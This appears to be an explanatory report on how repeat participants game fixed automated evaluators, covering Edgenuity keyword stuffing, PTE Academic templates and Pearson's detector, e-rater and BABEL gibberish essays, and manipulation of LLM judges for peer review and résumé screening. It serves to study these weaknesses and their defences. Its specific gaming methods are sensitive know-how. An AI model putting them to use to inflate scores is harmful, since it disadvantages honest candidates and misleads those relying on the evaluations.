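# How repeat participants adapt to a fixed AI evaluator, who gains, and what limits it

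## How repeated contact with the same evaluator becomes an advantage

An automated evaluator is a computer system that scores, ranks or screens submissions. Such systems mark essays, sort job applications, review scientific papers, rank web pages and rate other AI models. A *fixed evaluator* keeps the same scoring rule, or nearly the same one, over many submissions. People who submit to it repeatedly can learn from the results what raises a score and adjust their next submission, while people who submit only once have to guess. When the score determines who gets a place, a job or a top ranking, this difference in knowledge can decide which of two equally good submissions succeeds.

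At the start of the 2020 school year, a 12-year-old in Los Angeles scored 50 out of 100 on his first short-answer history homework on Edgenuity, an online learning platform. His mother, the historian Dana Simmons, looked at the correct answers that the platform displayed afterwards and guessed that the software was scanning for keywords, according to Techdirt's *Students, Parents Figure Out School Is Using AI To Grade Exams*. From then on the boy wrote two sentences and added a string of loosely relevant words, such as wealth, caravan, ship, India, China and Middle East for a question about the location of Constantinople. He got full marks on every assignment, "without learning a thing", as his mother put it in The Independent's *Students uncover method to manipulate AI grading algorithm*. Edgenuity had published the rule on its website, and it was more lenient than the family supposed. Where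 keywords set the score, a single match earned 100% and no match earned zero.

This is one family's account. Short answers made up only a small part of the coursework, and teachers could overrule the grader. But the pupil, the subject and the grader stayed the same while the mark doubled, so the most likely change was in what the family knew about the grader. More than 20,000 US schools were using the platform six months into the pandemic, according to Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system*, and other pupils had found that pasting the question into the answer box also earned a perfect score.

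### Repeat players in court

The legal scholar Marc Galanter described this kind of advantage in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974). He divided the people and organisations that use courts into "one-shotters", such as a spouse in a divorce or the victim of a car accident, and "repeat players", such as an insurance company or a prosecutor, though he saw these as two ends of a continuum. The repeat player knows from earlier cases what to expect, builds up expertise and has ready access to specialists. Because no single case matters much to it, it can also follow whatever policy gives the best overall result over a hundred cases, while the accident victim has only one case and has to avoid losing it.

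Galanter's list also included friendly relations with court staff, a reputation as a tough bargainer, and the chance to press for better rules. Friendly relations with staff don't carry over to software, but a repeat player's knowledge and ability to play the odds over many cases do. Repetition alone does not bring these benefits. Galanter's example was the destitute alcoholic, whom he considered the most common repeat player, but who has too few resources to use what he has seen.

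The most telling measurements come from arbitration, in which a private arbitrator rather than a court settles a dispute. In *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025) studied roughly 5,000 disputes between US consumers and their financial advisers. In these cases FINRA, the brokerage industry's regulator, draws a random list of arbitrators, and each side strikes names it does not want. Arbitrators who made below-average awards were about 50% more likely to get the case than those on the same list who made above-average ones. If both sides had known the arbitrators equally well, each would have struck those who leaned the other way, and leaning towards the industry would not have helped an arbitrator get work. An arbitrator one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awarded 14 percentage points less of the sum claimed, or $33,600 in the median case. When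 the regulator replaced unlimited strikes with four per list in 2007, the firms' advantage fell by more than half, which fits the idea that it came from knowing whom to strike.

It is less clear whether firms acquired this knowledge by arbitrating often. Egan and colleagues mention anecdotal reports that brokerage firms keep internal "strike lists", but they found only modest evidence that more experienced firms end up with friendlier arbitrators. Chandrasekher and Horton (2019) studied the question using 4,570 consumer awards from the American Arbitration Association in *Empirically Investigating the Source of the Repeat Player Effect in Consumer Arbitration*, a draft they marked as preliminary. Repeat players do win more. In a 2011 analysis by Alexander Colvin, which they cite, an employee's odds of winning were about 49% lower against an employer that appeared more than once in the data.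 But when Chandrasekher and Horton controlled for company size and other lasting traits, each further case added little or nothing to a company's chances. Repeat players may win more because they are large companies with good lawyers, which would help them in any forum.

Any comparison of veterans and newcomers before an AI evaluator has the same problem. A veteran may score higher because he knows the evaluator, or because he has money and talent that would have raised his score anyway. The Edgenuity case helps separate these explanations because it compares the same pupil at different times.

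### What changes when the judge is a fixed model

Brokerage firms gain by using what they know about judges to choose one. Participants facing a fixed AI evaluator usually can't choose, so they use what they know about it to shape their submissions.

That knowledge is also much easier to get when one model handles every case, because everyone's results are evidence about that model. In the data of Egan and colleagues, the arbitrator in an average case had handled 11 arbitrations in all, and the regulator's roster held more than 7,000 people. A party striking names from a list of arbitrators therefore has little evidence about each one.

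Anyone with access to the model can add to that evidence at will, whereas a litigant could not put a hypothetical case to an arbitrator even a dozen times. Many evaluators are now large language models (LLMs), the text-processing systems behind chatbots, and developers rent out the same models to the public. For the main experiment of *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), Yagubyan, an independent researcher, made 8,700 requests to two such models acting as judges. For *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), Sunkavalli, also an independent researcher, collected more than 110,000 responses from twelve models set to grade essays.

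The Edgenuity grader kept awarding full marks to answers that ended with the same string of keywords, which a human marker would have questioned after seeing it three times in a row. A trick like this keeps working until somebody changes the software or a person reads the answers. Tests run before an evaluator is in use can miss the problem. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey of AI in scientific peer review, points out that developers usually test AI reviewers on a fixed collection of old manuscripts, written without such a reviewer in mind. Once authors can watch or repeatedly query the system, they change what they submit, and the earlier test no longer reflects the conditions of use.

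### Four routes to a higher score

The Simmons family used the simplest method, learning from past scores. Every mark, ranking or rejection reveals something about how the evaluator works. This *feedback leakage* is greatest when the system shows the correct answers, as Edgenuity's did, and least when it gives only a pass or fail.

A participant can also practise on a copy of the evaluator without using up a real attempt, as is now possible in arbitration. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association and its international division (AAA-ICDR, 2025) launched an "AI arbitrator" for construction disputes that the parties argue on documents alone. Both parties must opt in, and a human arbitrator revises the draft where necessary and authorises the award. Four months later the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced a Resolution Simulator that a single party can use, with the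 same reasoning and analysis as the AI arbitrator. The party uploads claims and evidence as in a real case and receives a nonbinding simulated decision. A contractor with many disputes could in principle test several versions of a pleading and file the one that fares best, though in the real case a human arbitrator would still review the AI's draft.

Participants who can't access the evaluator's own model may be able to use a similar one instead. This works if there is *transfer*, which occurs when changes tuned on one evaluator also raise scores from another. The extent of transfer needs to be measured case by case.

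Participants who lack the time or volume to learn for themselves can buy some of a repeat player's knowledge from a *broker*: a coach, agency, consultant or toolmaker who gathers experience from many clients. In securities arbitration, specialist lawyers are the brokers. Egan and colleagues found that consumers who hired one got arbitrators whose awards were 8.14 percentage points higher than those of the arbitrators self-represented consumers got. They speculate that so few people hire a specialist because finding one already takes some of the sophistication the specialist is supposed to supply. Law firms have also begun to prepare for the AI arbitrator, and Dechert has advised practitioners to learn its workflow and consider testing it with a simulator.

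The remaining route, *best-of-n selection*, requires no understanding of the evaluator. A participant makes n attempts and keeps only the one with the highest score. The effect depends on what makes up the scores.

### Quality, bias and noise

A simple model separates the parts:

score = true quality + style bias + random noise

*True quality* is whatever the evaluator is meant to measure. The style bias is a constant reward for a feature unrelated to quality, such as length or a certain tone. The noise differs from one scoring to the next and averages to zero.

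LLM judges can give different verdicts when asked the same question again. Yagubyan had two judges compare a pair of answers 50 times for each of 29 questions, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's own majority. On one question the figure reached 56%. The answers were deliberately close in quality, so judges should reverse themselves less often when one answer is clearly better. Setting the models to their least random mode reduced the inconsistency but didn't eliminate it. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), even the most consistent judge gave the same judgment in all three runs only 61.3% of the time on a benchmark of chatbot conversations.

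Suppose an essay has a true quality of 70 and the grader's noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points. A single attempt scores 70 on average. The best of five independent attempts averages 1.16 standard deviations above that, and the best of 27 averages about 2.0 above it. Suppose also that this grader adds 5 points for a certain style.

| Attempts | Plain style, best score kept | Same entry scored afresh | Favoured style, best score kept | Same entry scored afresh |
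|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 70 | 75 | 75 |
| 5 | 74.7 | 70 | 79.7 | 75 |
| 27 | 78 | 70 | 83 | 75 |

Five attempts add almost as much as the favoured style does, and 27 add more. But the winning entry won because its noise happened to be high. When it is scored again, the new noise averages zero, so the gain from selection disappears and only the 5 points for style remain. Returns from extra attempts also diminish quickly, and a hundred attempts raise the best score by only about 2.5 standard deviations.

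Given the same figures, a one-shot participant cannot detect the style bias. With work of equal quality, it takes about five scores in each style for a 5-point difference to reach two standard errors. A repeat participant has those ten scores after a season, while a broker with ten clients has them after one round, even if each client submits only once.

In practice, a writer's drafts usually differ in quality and style, so choosing the highest-scoring one selects partly for quality, partly for style and partly for luck. Suppose that across one writer's drafts, true quality and the style reward each vary with a standard deviation of 2 points and the noise with 1, all independently. The variances (4, 4 and 1) add up to 9, so total scores have a standard deviation of 3, and the best of five drafts scores on average 3.5 points above the writer's mean. This gain divides in proportion to the variances,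 into about 1.55 points of real quality, 1.55 of style and 0.4 of luck. Having the same grader score the chosen draft again removes only the luck. Removing the style gain as well requires a different judge that doesn't reward the same style.

What counts as luck or bias also depends on how the grader works. A grader with no randomness gives an unchanged text the same mark each time, so resubmitting it gains nothing. A slight rewording may still change the mark, and any gain from a lucky wording recurs when the same grader rereads it. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026), repeatedly rewording only the abstract moved one paper from borderline reject to borderline accept.

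Averaging several readings is a common way to reduce noise, but it does not reduce bias. Sunkavalli had twelve models grade 2,377 essays, most of them several times. One or two readings were enough to make a model's scores self-consistent, and further readings did not bring them closer to the human marks. The models agreed with human markers about equally well in ranking the essays, but differed in severity by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale.

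Sunkavalli's results also show that a "fixed" evaluator can change when a newer model replaces the old one. Severity changed in all five comparisons between an older and a newer model from the same provider, in one case by 133 points. Such a change can act as a *refresh*, meaning that it makes what participants learned earlier less useful, but it doesn't have to. A grader that becomes harsher towards everyone may fail more people at the pass mark and still reward the favoured style exactly as before.

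### Gaming, improvement and degrees of evidence

Some adaptations improve the work itself. A pupil who learns dates and place names because a grader rewards them has still learned some history. *Gaming* means raising the score without a matching rise in true quality, and many real adaptations are partly gaming and partly improvement, like the best of five drafts above. Relying on the score to tell the two apart is risky because, under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops working well once people start aiming at it. *Review Arcade* (2026) applies the law to AI reviewers, whose scores may no longer reflect the quality of papers once authors write to score well. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026), an experiment in rewriting papers, likewise warns against reading its own score increases as gains in scientific merit.

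Telling them apart requires a *held-out check*, a measure of true quality that participants neither see nor get feedback from. *LLM-REVal* (2025) includes a small one. In its simulations, LLM reviewers scored LLM-written papers above matched human-written papers. Two human annotators then judged the 15 pairs with the widest gaps in favour of the LLM-written paper. They preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of cases and the LLM-written paper in 33.3%. These 30 judgments show that a style bias exists, but they are weak evidence of its usual size because they cover only the most extreme pairs.

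Claims about gaming also vary in strength, so it helps to grade them. A level-one claim is that the evaluator *can* be gamed, meaning that somebody, often a researcher, has raised a score without raising quality. Most laboratory demonstrations support claims at this level.

Level two is that experienced participants *do* game the evaluator in ordinary use. The Edgenuity pupils are a clear example. Companies' financial disclosures are a less clear one. Cao and colleagues found in 2023 that companies revise their disclosures once they know machines read them, and *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) cites this finding as a caution. The revisions show that companies adapt, but they count as gaming only if the new disclosures inform readers no better than the old ones.

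At level three, repeat participants gain *at others' expense*. The Edgenuity case doesn't reach this level, because a perfect homework mark takes nothing from a classmate unless the marks help decide a ranking or who gets a scarce place. The arbitration research does find losses to the other side. Egan and colleagues estimate from a calibrated model that consumers would receive $60,000 more on average if neither side had a say in choosing the arbitrator. About 40% of that comes from arbitrators who tilt their awards towards the industry to get picked, which hurts even a consumer who knows exactly which arbitrators to strike. To show the same for an AI evaluator, a study would need to identify the people who lost out and use a held-out check to show that their submissions were at least as good as the ones that beat them.

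## Machine-scored English tests and essays

Many people take the Pearson Test of English Academic (PTE Academic) to qualify to live in another country, so they have more at stake than the Edgenuity pupils, who were working for homework marks. The same software can score them up to a dozen times a year. The education company Pearson launched the computer-based test in 2009. Hughes and Clesham (2025) report in *Establishing score concordance between the enhanced PTE Academic and IELTS Academic* that about half of test takers want to migrate and a large share of the rest want to study abroad. Indians made up 37% of test takers in 2024, followed by Chinese (12%) and Nepalese (11%).

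Australia accepts the test as proof of English for its visas. The government sorts applicants into levels, each with a minimum score in listening, reading, speaking and writing. Until August 2025, "superior" English meant at least 79 out of 90 in each of the four skills, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Superior English* page. A result can stay valid for up to three years, and an applicant needs only one that meets the minimum scores, even if earlier attempts fell short.

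Under Pearson's *PTE Retake Policy*, in force since August 2024, a person can take the test up to 12 times in 12 months, but can book the next sitting only after receiving the scores from the last one, usually within two days. The coaching firm PTE Panacea, in *How the New PTE Retake Policy Works*, explains the cap as protection against people who book tests to collect the questions. Candidates get limited feedback from one sitting because the report gives only an overall score and one for each skill. They can see that speaking went badly but not which task went wrong. A coach who compares reports from a few hundred clients can work out much more.

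Retaking the test raises the chance of passing even for someone who learns nothing. For the current version, Hughes and Clesham put the standard error of measurement in speaking at 5.75 points on a scale from 10 to 90. If errors are independent, a candidate whose true level is that far below the pass mark, and who clears the other three skills easily, has a 16% chance of passing by luck in one sitting, a 40% chance of passing at least once in three, and an 87% chance in twelve. A visa office that accepts the best result cannot tell this best-of-n selection from progress.

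### What the software scores

According to Pearson's *PTE Academic Test Taker Score Guide*, expert markers rate sample answers to every speaking and writing question, and Pearson trains its scoring software to reproduce those ratings. For essays, the software uses latent semantic analysis, a statistical method that infers from large bodies of text which words and passages are close in meaning. For speech, it recognises the words, picks out segments, syllables and phrases, and estimates from these how well the person spoke.

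Pearson reports that machine scores closely match human marks, with a correlation of 0.88 across more than 50,000 written responses and 0.96 across more than 400,000 spoken ones. These correlations can stay high even if a small group's memorised answers score too well, because a few responses have little effect on a figure calculated from so many.

The scoring order also matters. In the Describe Image task, candidates have 25 seconds to study a picture or chart and 40 seconds to describe it aloud. Content is scored first, and an answer that gets zero for content earns nothing. Any other answer can earn up to five points for pronunciation and five for fluency, plus up to six for content in the current guide. If the points are simply added, an answer with one point for content and flawless delivery gets 11 out of 16. Candidates with weak English can therefore gain a lot from any text that they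 can recite smoothly and that scores above zero for content.

### Templates with slots for the topic

Memorising a good essay works only if the right question comes up, and Pearson draws its questions from a large pool. Coaches and candidates solved this with templates, fixed texts with gaps for the topic. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Pearson researchers, describes how a web search for "PTE templates" brings up forums, influencers and test-preparation companies that promote their templates as a sure route to a high score. In a good template, the coach has already written the advanced vocabulary, linking phrases, varied sentences and clean grammar of a strong essay, and the candidate adds only a few nouns.

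*Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems* (Hughes and Clesham, 2024), Pearson's main account of the problem, quotes an essay template that begins "In this burgeoning epoch of science and technology" and leaves four places for the topic in its opening paragraph alone. The same template circulates for several other English tests with essays, so candidates evidently expect it to work there too. Templates for spoken answers are cruder. In one, the candidate calls the picture beautiful, mentions having 40 seconds to talk about it, names three colours and three numbers, and concludes that the picture is very informative. Some people choose the colours and numbers before the test, regardless of what the image will show.

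Hughes and Clesham remark that the picture speech does not score particularly well. They also avoid the word "cheating", because some candidates set out to misrepresent their English while others believe they are following sound advice. They define gaming as any response strategy that bypasses or obscures the skill under test. This report's definition is similar but also requires the score to rise.

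### From a content check to human markers

From the start, the software gave zero to answers that were off-topic, unintelligible, the wrong length or not in English. Pearson called this check the content gatekeeper, and it caught simple templates unrelated to the question. Later templates got past it. A well-made template can look relevant to almost any topic when read on its own, and Hughes and Clesham concede that expert human markers also had trouble spotting such templates.

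In 2022 Pearson added a template detector to the essay, Describe Image and Retell Lecture (in which candidates summarise a short recording aloud). It gives each response a gaming score from 0 to 1, based on how much of the text resembles known templates, how densely the template passages occur, how much original content remains and how coherent the response is. When the score passed a set threshold, the software gave the response zero with no human involved. Ordinary phrases such as "in conclusion" are not supposed to trigger the detector, and Pearson's researchers checked the template collection by hand to keep them out.

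While building that collection, they looked for signs that candidates had memorised answers to particular leaked questions, but found the same templates across many different questions. Candidates were learning an all-purpose frame and fitting it to the question with varying amounts of effort. Because these templates work for any question, replacing the questions does little to prevent their use.

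Before using the detector, Pearson compared it with two human markers who worked independently and could not see the gaming scores.

| | Essays | Spoken responses |
|---|---|---|
| Responses checked | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Both markers agreed with each other | 1,530 (76.5%) | 823 (82.3%) |
| Flagged by the software, passed by both markers | 16 | 0 |

Only 16 of the 1,530 essays were apparent false alarms. Pearson re-examined them, found large amounts of template text in every one, and counted none as a mistake. The reviewers already knew what the software had flagged, so this second review is weaker evidence than the blind marking. The comparison also excludes the 470 essays and 177 spoken responses on which the two markers disagreed, where a zero would be hardest to justify to the test taker.

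Markers also disagreed in a similar exercise with 4,000 essays, reported by Samant and colleagues. Two readers agreed 77% of the time on whether an essay showed templating, but they would have agreed about 59% of the time by chance, given how often each said yes. They disagreed partly because a marker who meets a template for the first time tends to give the candidate the benefit of the doubt, and recognises it only after seeing nearly the same words several times. A teacher with one class soon notices a repeated template, but Pearson distributes responses anonymously among many markers, so each may see a given template too rarely to recognise it.

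Pearson then gave the markers the detector's findings. From November 2024, both a person and the software scored the content of every Describe Image and Retell Lecture response. The human marker saw a label showing whether the detector had found significant, some, or little to no evidence of gaming. If the two content scores differed, a senior marker decided. The change was fairly clearly aimed at "templated responses", a term that a writer for the teaching website TOEFL Resources counted at least 37 times in the webinar where Pearson explained it.

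The new layer was meant for responses that are suspicious but fall short of the threshold for an automatic zero. Hughes and Clesham tested it on 998 people in a field trial and found a correlation of 0.95 between speaking scores with and without the human markers. They take this as reassurance that honest candidates' scores will not change. The figure is less informative about candidates who use templates. Both sets of scores include the same machine marks for pronunciation and fluency and for all the other speaking tasks, so they would correlate strongly even if the human markers had severely cut the content scores of a small group. The markers in the trial also worked without the detector's labels, the main new feature of the arrangement.

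In August 2025 Pearson extended human marking of content to seven of the 22 question types, according to its *PTE changes 2025*. These include the essay, two written summaries and two new speaking tasks, which Pearson (2025) announced that July: responding to a situation and summarising a group discussion. For the essay, people also review the structure and the range of language. Only the software scores pronunciation and fluency, which Pearson presents as a guarantee that nobody will judge a candidate's accent. Human markers therefore still don't check for tricks aimed at how an answer sounds rather than what it contains.

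### Detection jumps, then decays

According to a 2025 paper by Samant and colleagues, the essay detector cuts each known template into shorter pieces, because candidates mix parts of several. It then moves a window along the essay a few words at a time, looking for passages that match a piece of template or the wording of the question, allowing for small changes in spelling. It counts the words that match neither, which are presumably the candidate's own, and a classifier uses these counts to decide whether the essay is heavily templated.

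The researchers trained the classifier on 213 essays and tested it on 106 more. Human experts had labelled 55 of the test essays as heavily templated. The software flagged 32 of these and no others, so every flag was correct (100% precision) and it found 58.2% of the heavily templated essays (its recall). With only 32 flags, the true share of wrong flags could still be as high as about 9%. The software missed some of the other 23 essays because the experts were stricter, and others because they used templates that were not on its list.

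Recall is low partly because Pearson sets the threshold high, since wrongly giving an honest candidate zero is worse than letting a template through. But the test set suggests that the software would miss roughly four in ten heavily templated essays, and a candidate who knew this might well take the risk.

After Pearson released the first version of the detector, the share of responses it flagged declined steadily. The researchers inspected recent responses and social media and found that candidates had switched to new templates. Influencers and forum users were telling each other that the "algorithm had changed" and that "PTE banned templates". Pearson added the new templates to the list and built software to discover others automatically. Detection jumped again with the next release, then declined again as the advice shifted. The paper's chart shows this pattern repeating over several months,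 but Pearson removed the percentages and dates, so outsiders cannot tell how large the jumps were or how long each one lasted.

This is the clearest record of repeat players adapting to a fixed evaluator in everyday use, and it comes from the company with the least reason to publicise the problem. It puts the case at level two of the scale set out earlier, where experienced participants game the test. Each new release is only a temporary refresh, because a list-based detector can't recognise a template nobody has listed yet.

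Template detection probably favours people with up-to-date advice. Pearson's discovery software searches large numbers of responses for nearly identical passages, so a template becomes easier to detect as more people use it. Someone who copies last year's free template from a forum is therefore more likely to get a zero than someone whose coach handed out a new one last week. Coaches also have to keep writing new templates, and the more widely a template sells, the sooner they have to replace it.

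The advice has also changed. Samant and colleagues report that online video makers increasingly remind viewers that a template alone will not earn a high score. They tell candidates to write about the actual question, fill the gaps with more than single words, and check their grammar and spelling. A candidate who can do all that has learned some English, so the detector seems to have pushed part of the gaming towards real improvement. The researchers offer this as an observation and did not measure how many candidates follow the newer advice.

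### What repeat test takers gained

None of this shows how many points a template is worth, and studies of people who took the test several times only partly answer that question. Knoch, Huisman and colleagues (2020), in *Drawing on repeat test takers to study test preparation practices*, interviewed 60 such people. The test takers adjusted their preparation after each sitting according to their latest results, as a repeat player should. Significant improvements were most common in speaking, and some of the strategies behind them had little to do with speaking English well.

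*A Case Study of Washback and Test Preparation* summarises a study by Zou, Zheng and Wang (2025), in which many test-takers had worked on fluency and pronunciation because high-scoring friends or coaches had told them that faster speech earned more points. Many also practised with voice-recognition systems such as Google's to get a sense of how a machine processes speech. In the previous section's terms, they were practising on a stand-in evaluator and hoping for transfer. Nobody seems to have tested whether Google's system and Pearson's use similar criteria for clear speech.

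Zou and colleagues also interviewed ten Chinese test takers, half of whom had attended classes that supplied questions from earlier sittings, tactics for each task and template responses. Participants said they raised their speaking scores by talking without a pause and by changing the quality of their voice. One said "you can score really high in speaking" without having especially strong speaking skills. Ten people's impressions are weak evidence of what caused a score to rise, but they match the interviews by Knoch and colleagues, in which the gains were also in speaking, where delivery earns many of the points.

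Essay scores seem to follow a different pattern. *Examining sources of variability in repeaters' L2 writing scores* (Barkaoui, 2019) analysed 1,000 people who had each taken the test at least three times. Their writing scores rose at first and then declined. Measures of retesting were not significantly related to how the scores changed. General English ability, as measured by the other parts of the test, was the strongest predictor of both the first writing score and how it changed afterwards. If repeated testing had taught people to exploit the essay marker, their scores should have kept rising, or at least held steady.

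The sample of people who sat the test three or more times leaves out many of those who learned fastest, because people who got the score they needed on the first or second attempt mostly had no reason to return. An older study by Ma, which Zou and colleagues also summarise, followed 25 undergraduates at a coaching centre in Beijing over two sittings about six months apart. It found small gains in listening and writing, which half a year of English lessons might have produced. All these score data come from before the 2022 detector, so they can't show how much the detector reduced the rewards of gaming.

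The studies suggest that experience with the test helps most in speaking and much less, or only briefly, in writing. None of them includes a held-out check, such as an interview with an examiner the candidates had not prepared for, so it's impossible to say how much of the gain in speaking came from better English.

### Coaching that doesn't work

The knowledge that brokers sell can be wrong. Hughes and Clesham describe coaches who told candidates to repeat only part of a sentence in the Repeat Sentence task, on the theory that more words mean more chances of error. Other candidates had learned to fill every second with padding, imitate a British accent, speak unnaturally fast or talk like a robot. Pearson attributes all this to false assumptions about the software.

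Pearson has an interest in persuading people that its software can't be tricked, and some of the coaches' advice may be less foolish than it sounds. The current score guide gives three points for content if a candidate repeats every word of a sentence in the right order, and two for at least half of the words. Stopping halfway loses one point, but a candidate who would otherwise stumble through the second half might recover it in fluency, which carries up to five. Coaches are paid whether or not the tip helps, and it hurts a candidate who could have repeated the whole sentence.

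Clients have trouble finding out which group they belong to. A speaking score with a standard error of 5.75 points can easily rise or fall by several points between sittings with no change in ability. If someone takes a course, practises English for two months and then scores six points higher, the gain could come from the course, the practice or chance, and the coach will credit the course. Those who keep retaking the test until they pass are likely to credit whatever they tried last. A coaching business can therefore thrive whether or not its methods work, and its clients may even leave with worse speaking habits than they had before.

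### Australia's new thresholds

On 7 August 2025 Australia replaced its uniform PTE thresholds with separate ones for each skill. Pearson's *New DHA visa requirements for PTE Academic* lists the old and new scores.

| Minimum score | Vocational | Competent | Proficient | Superior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, every skill | 36 | 50 | 65 | 79 |
| New, listening | 33 | 47 | 58 | 69 |
| New, reading | 36 | 48 | 59 | 70 |
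| New, speaking | 24 | 54 | 76 | 88 |
| New, writing | 29 | 51 | 69 | 85 |

At the superior level, the requirement rose by nine points in speaking, the skill in which repeat test takers had gained most, and fell by ten in listening. In the explanatory statement to the *Migration (Specification of Language Tests, Test Scores and Passports) Instrument 2025* (2025), the Australian Government attributes the new scores to a selection process for test providers that it began in July 2022. It set new scores for the other accepted tests at the same time, and the statement doesn't mention test takers gaming the test.

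The new thresholds come from a comparison with IELTS, a rival English test with human examiners for speaking and writing. In their 2025 study, Hughes and Clesham had 1,522 people take both PTE and IELTS within 90 days and matched the scores by rank. If a tenth of the group reached a certain IELTS score in speaking, the equivalent PTE score was the one that a tenth of the group reached. All 16 new thresholds are exactly the PTE scores at which IELTS bands 5, 6, 7 and 8 begin in this study.

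The pattern also counts against the idea of a penalty for gaming. The speaking requirement fell from 36 to 24 at the vocational level, but it should have risen at every level if the software had simply been too generous to speakers. Requirements fell at the low end of the scale and rose at the high end, as one would expect when matching two tests that spread people out differently. In this group, speaking scores were spread far more widely on PTE than on IELTS, where examiners gave most people similar marks. Pearson calculates that almost 90% of the participants would stay in the same category or move to a higher one.

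A recalibration like this could still unintentionally compensate for some gaming. If tricks raise PTE speaking scores across the whole group, matching by rank will assign a higher PTE score to the same IELTS band, and candidates who use no tricks will also have to reach that score. The published data don't show whether this happened. The estimates also rest on little data at the top of the scale, where the stakes are highest. Only 15 people in the study had an IELTS writing score of 8, the band that corresponds to the new requirement of 85.

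### The earlier case of e-rater

The American testing organisation ETS met the same problem years before with its essay-scoring software, e-rater. *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, 2014) summarises work the researchers first published in 2012 on the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. For most groups of test takers, average scores from e-rater and from human markers were almost identical. For test takers from mainland China, however, e-rater's scores on one of the two GRE essays averaged more than half a point higher than the human ones on a six-point scale, a gap of 0.60 standard deviations. A TOEFL Resources blog post, *A Few More e-rater Notes*, cites ETS research that found a smaller gap of 0.25 on TOEFL, the organisation's English test.

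The researchers found no such gap in Taiwan, where test takers also speak Chinese, so their first language can't be the cause. One explanation they proposed was that coaching schools that had students memorise large chunks of text were dominant on the mainland. E-rater would give high scores for the clean grammar and structure, while a human marker who recognised that the passage was somewhat off topic would score it lower. This fits well with Pearson's later findings, but it was a hypothesis about averages, and the comparison did not identify which essays contained memorised passages.

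ETS already kept the gap out of people's GRE results by using e-rater only as a "check score". A human marked the essay, and ETS compared e-rater's score with the human's to catch large discrepancies instead of averaging the two. Bridgeman and colleagues saw their findings as further support for this design. Ramineni and Williamson (2018) confirmed in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* that it had prevented harm to reported scores. Anything coaching schools had learned about raising e-rater scores was therefore of little use on the GRE itself.

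Ramineni and Williamson also asked human markers about "shell text", ETS's term for memorised framework passages. TOEFL Resources' *TOEFL Gangnam Style Part Four* quotes the relevant part of their report. The markers knew that shell text was common in essays from China and did not regard it as bad writing. They had been trained to treat it neutrally and look for original ideas beyond it. E-rater had no such training and "may be overscoring essays with the heavy presence of shell text". Neutral treatment is milder than Pearson's zero because it removes the reward for reciting without punishing it, so a candidate whom the marker misjudges loses little.

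A fixed scorer can also favour or harm a group that isn't trying to game it. E-rater gave African American test takers lower scores than human markers did. In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman (2020) suggests this is because the software is good at detecting non-standard verb forms, which are a feature of some African American English, but poor at detecting missing articles, a common error among Chinese speakers.

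In 2014 Perelman, a writing specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and three undergraduates built BABEL, a program that turns one to three keywords into an essay of grammatical gibberish, with claims such as "student is both inquisitive and tranquil". The work took only four weekly meetings. Perelman submitted 38 of these essays to an ETS practice service that scored them with e-rater. None received less than 4 out of 6, and 16 received the full 6. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long, close to the limit of 1,000. Long essays full of odd words did well because e-rater estimated vocabulary from the rarity and length of words, and organisation from the number and length of an essay's parts.

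The experiment is purely a level-one demonstration. Perelman points out that nobody can run BABEL in a supervised test room. A live GRE essay would also have gone to a human marker. He got similar results from three other scoring programs but did not test the one behind PTE. In 2012, Pearson refused a request to give him access. An ETS study found only a modest gain when researchers replaced 5% of an essay's words with longer and rarer ones, which is probably closer to what a coached student could do from memory.

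ETS responded with a filter that flags BABEL essays. Perelman objected that the scoring itself had changed too little. In one set of 20,000 flagged essays, an updated e-rater still gave about three quarters a 5 out of 6. Pearson's detector has the same basic design, in which a separate program looks for known tricks while the scorer still rewards much the same features as before. Even with an excellent filter, the scorer will still overrate the next kind of text that has the surface features it rewards.

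ETS's *AI-Assisted Writing* reports that e-rater gives essays written by generative AI higher scores than human markers do, because the humans also judge the reasoning and the use of evidence. ETS argues that AI has changed the assumptions on which such systems were built, and does not consider e-rater itself flawed. Candidates in a test centre can't consult a chatbot, but their coaches could use one to write a new template for every client, leaving Pearson's discovery software without the repeated passages it searches for.

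## Résumé screening by language models

Employers that receive more applications than they can read use software to decide which ones a recruiter will see. Older programs mostly compare the words in a résumé with those in the job advertisement, much as the Edgenuity grader looked for keywords. A language model can also credit relevant experience that the applicant describes in different words.

An employer can ask the model for a yes or no, a grade, a number, a check of each required qualification, a choice between two résumés, or a ranking of the whole pile. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, compared these six formats using four models and 210 résumés for 14 kinds of job. Numbers generally reflected differences in qualifications better than yes-or-no answers did. When a model chose between two résumés, its choice depended partly on which came first.

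Models do fairly well when one candidate is clearly better. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), Castleman, Shen and colleagues built pairs of résumés in which one candidate had all the relevant qualifications of the other and a few more. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the stronger models they tested, picked the better candidate in 96% of pairs. But when two candidates were equally qualified, models often picked one even though they were free to pick neither. Many candidates on a competitive shortlist are about equally qualified, so writing style can determine who gets an interview.

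### One screener, many employers

A job seeker who applies once to each of thirty companies faces the same evaluator thirty times if they all use the same screening product. Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *Two Tickets are Better than One*, note that employers buy their scoring software from outside suppliers and have little control over how it works. Castleman and colleagues suspect that many smaller companies and government agencies use a general-purpose language model without modifying it, though business secrecy prevents reliable statistics.

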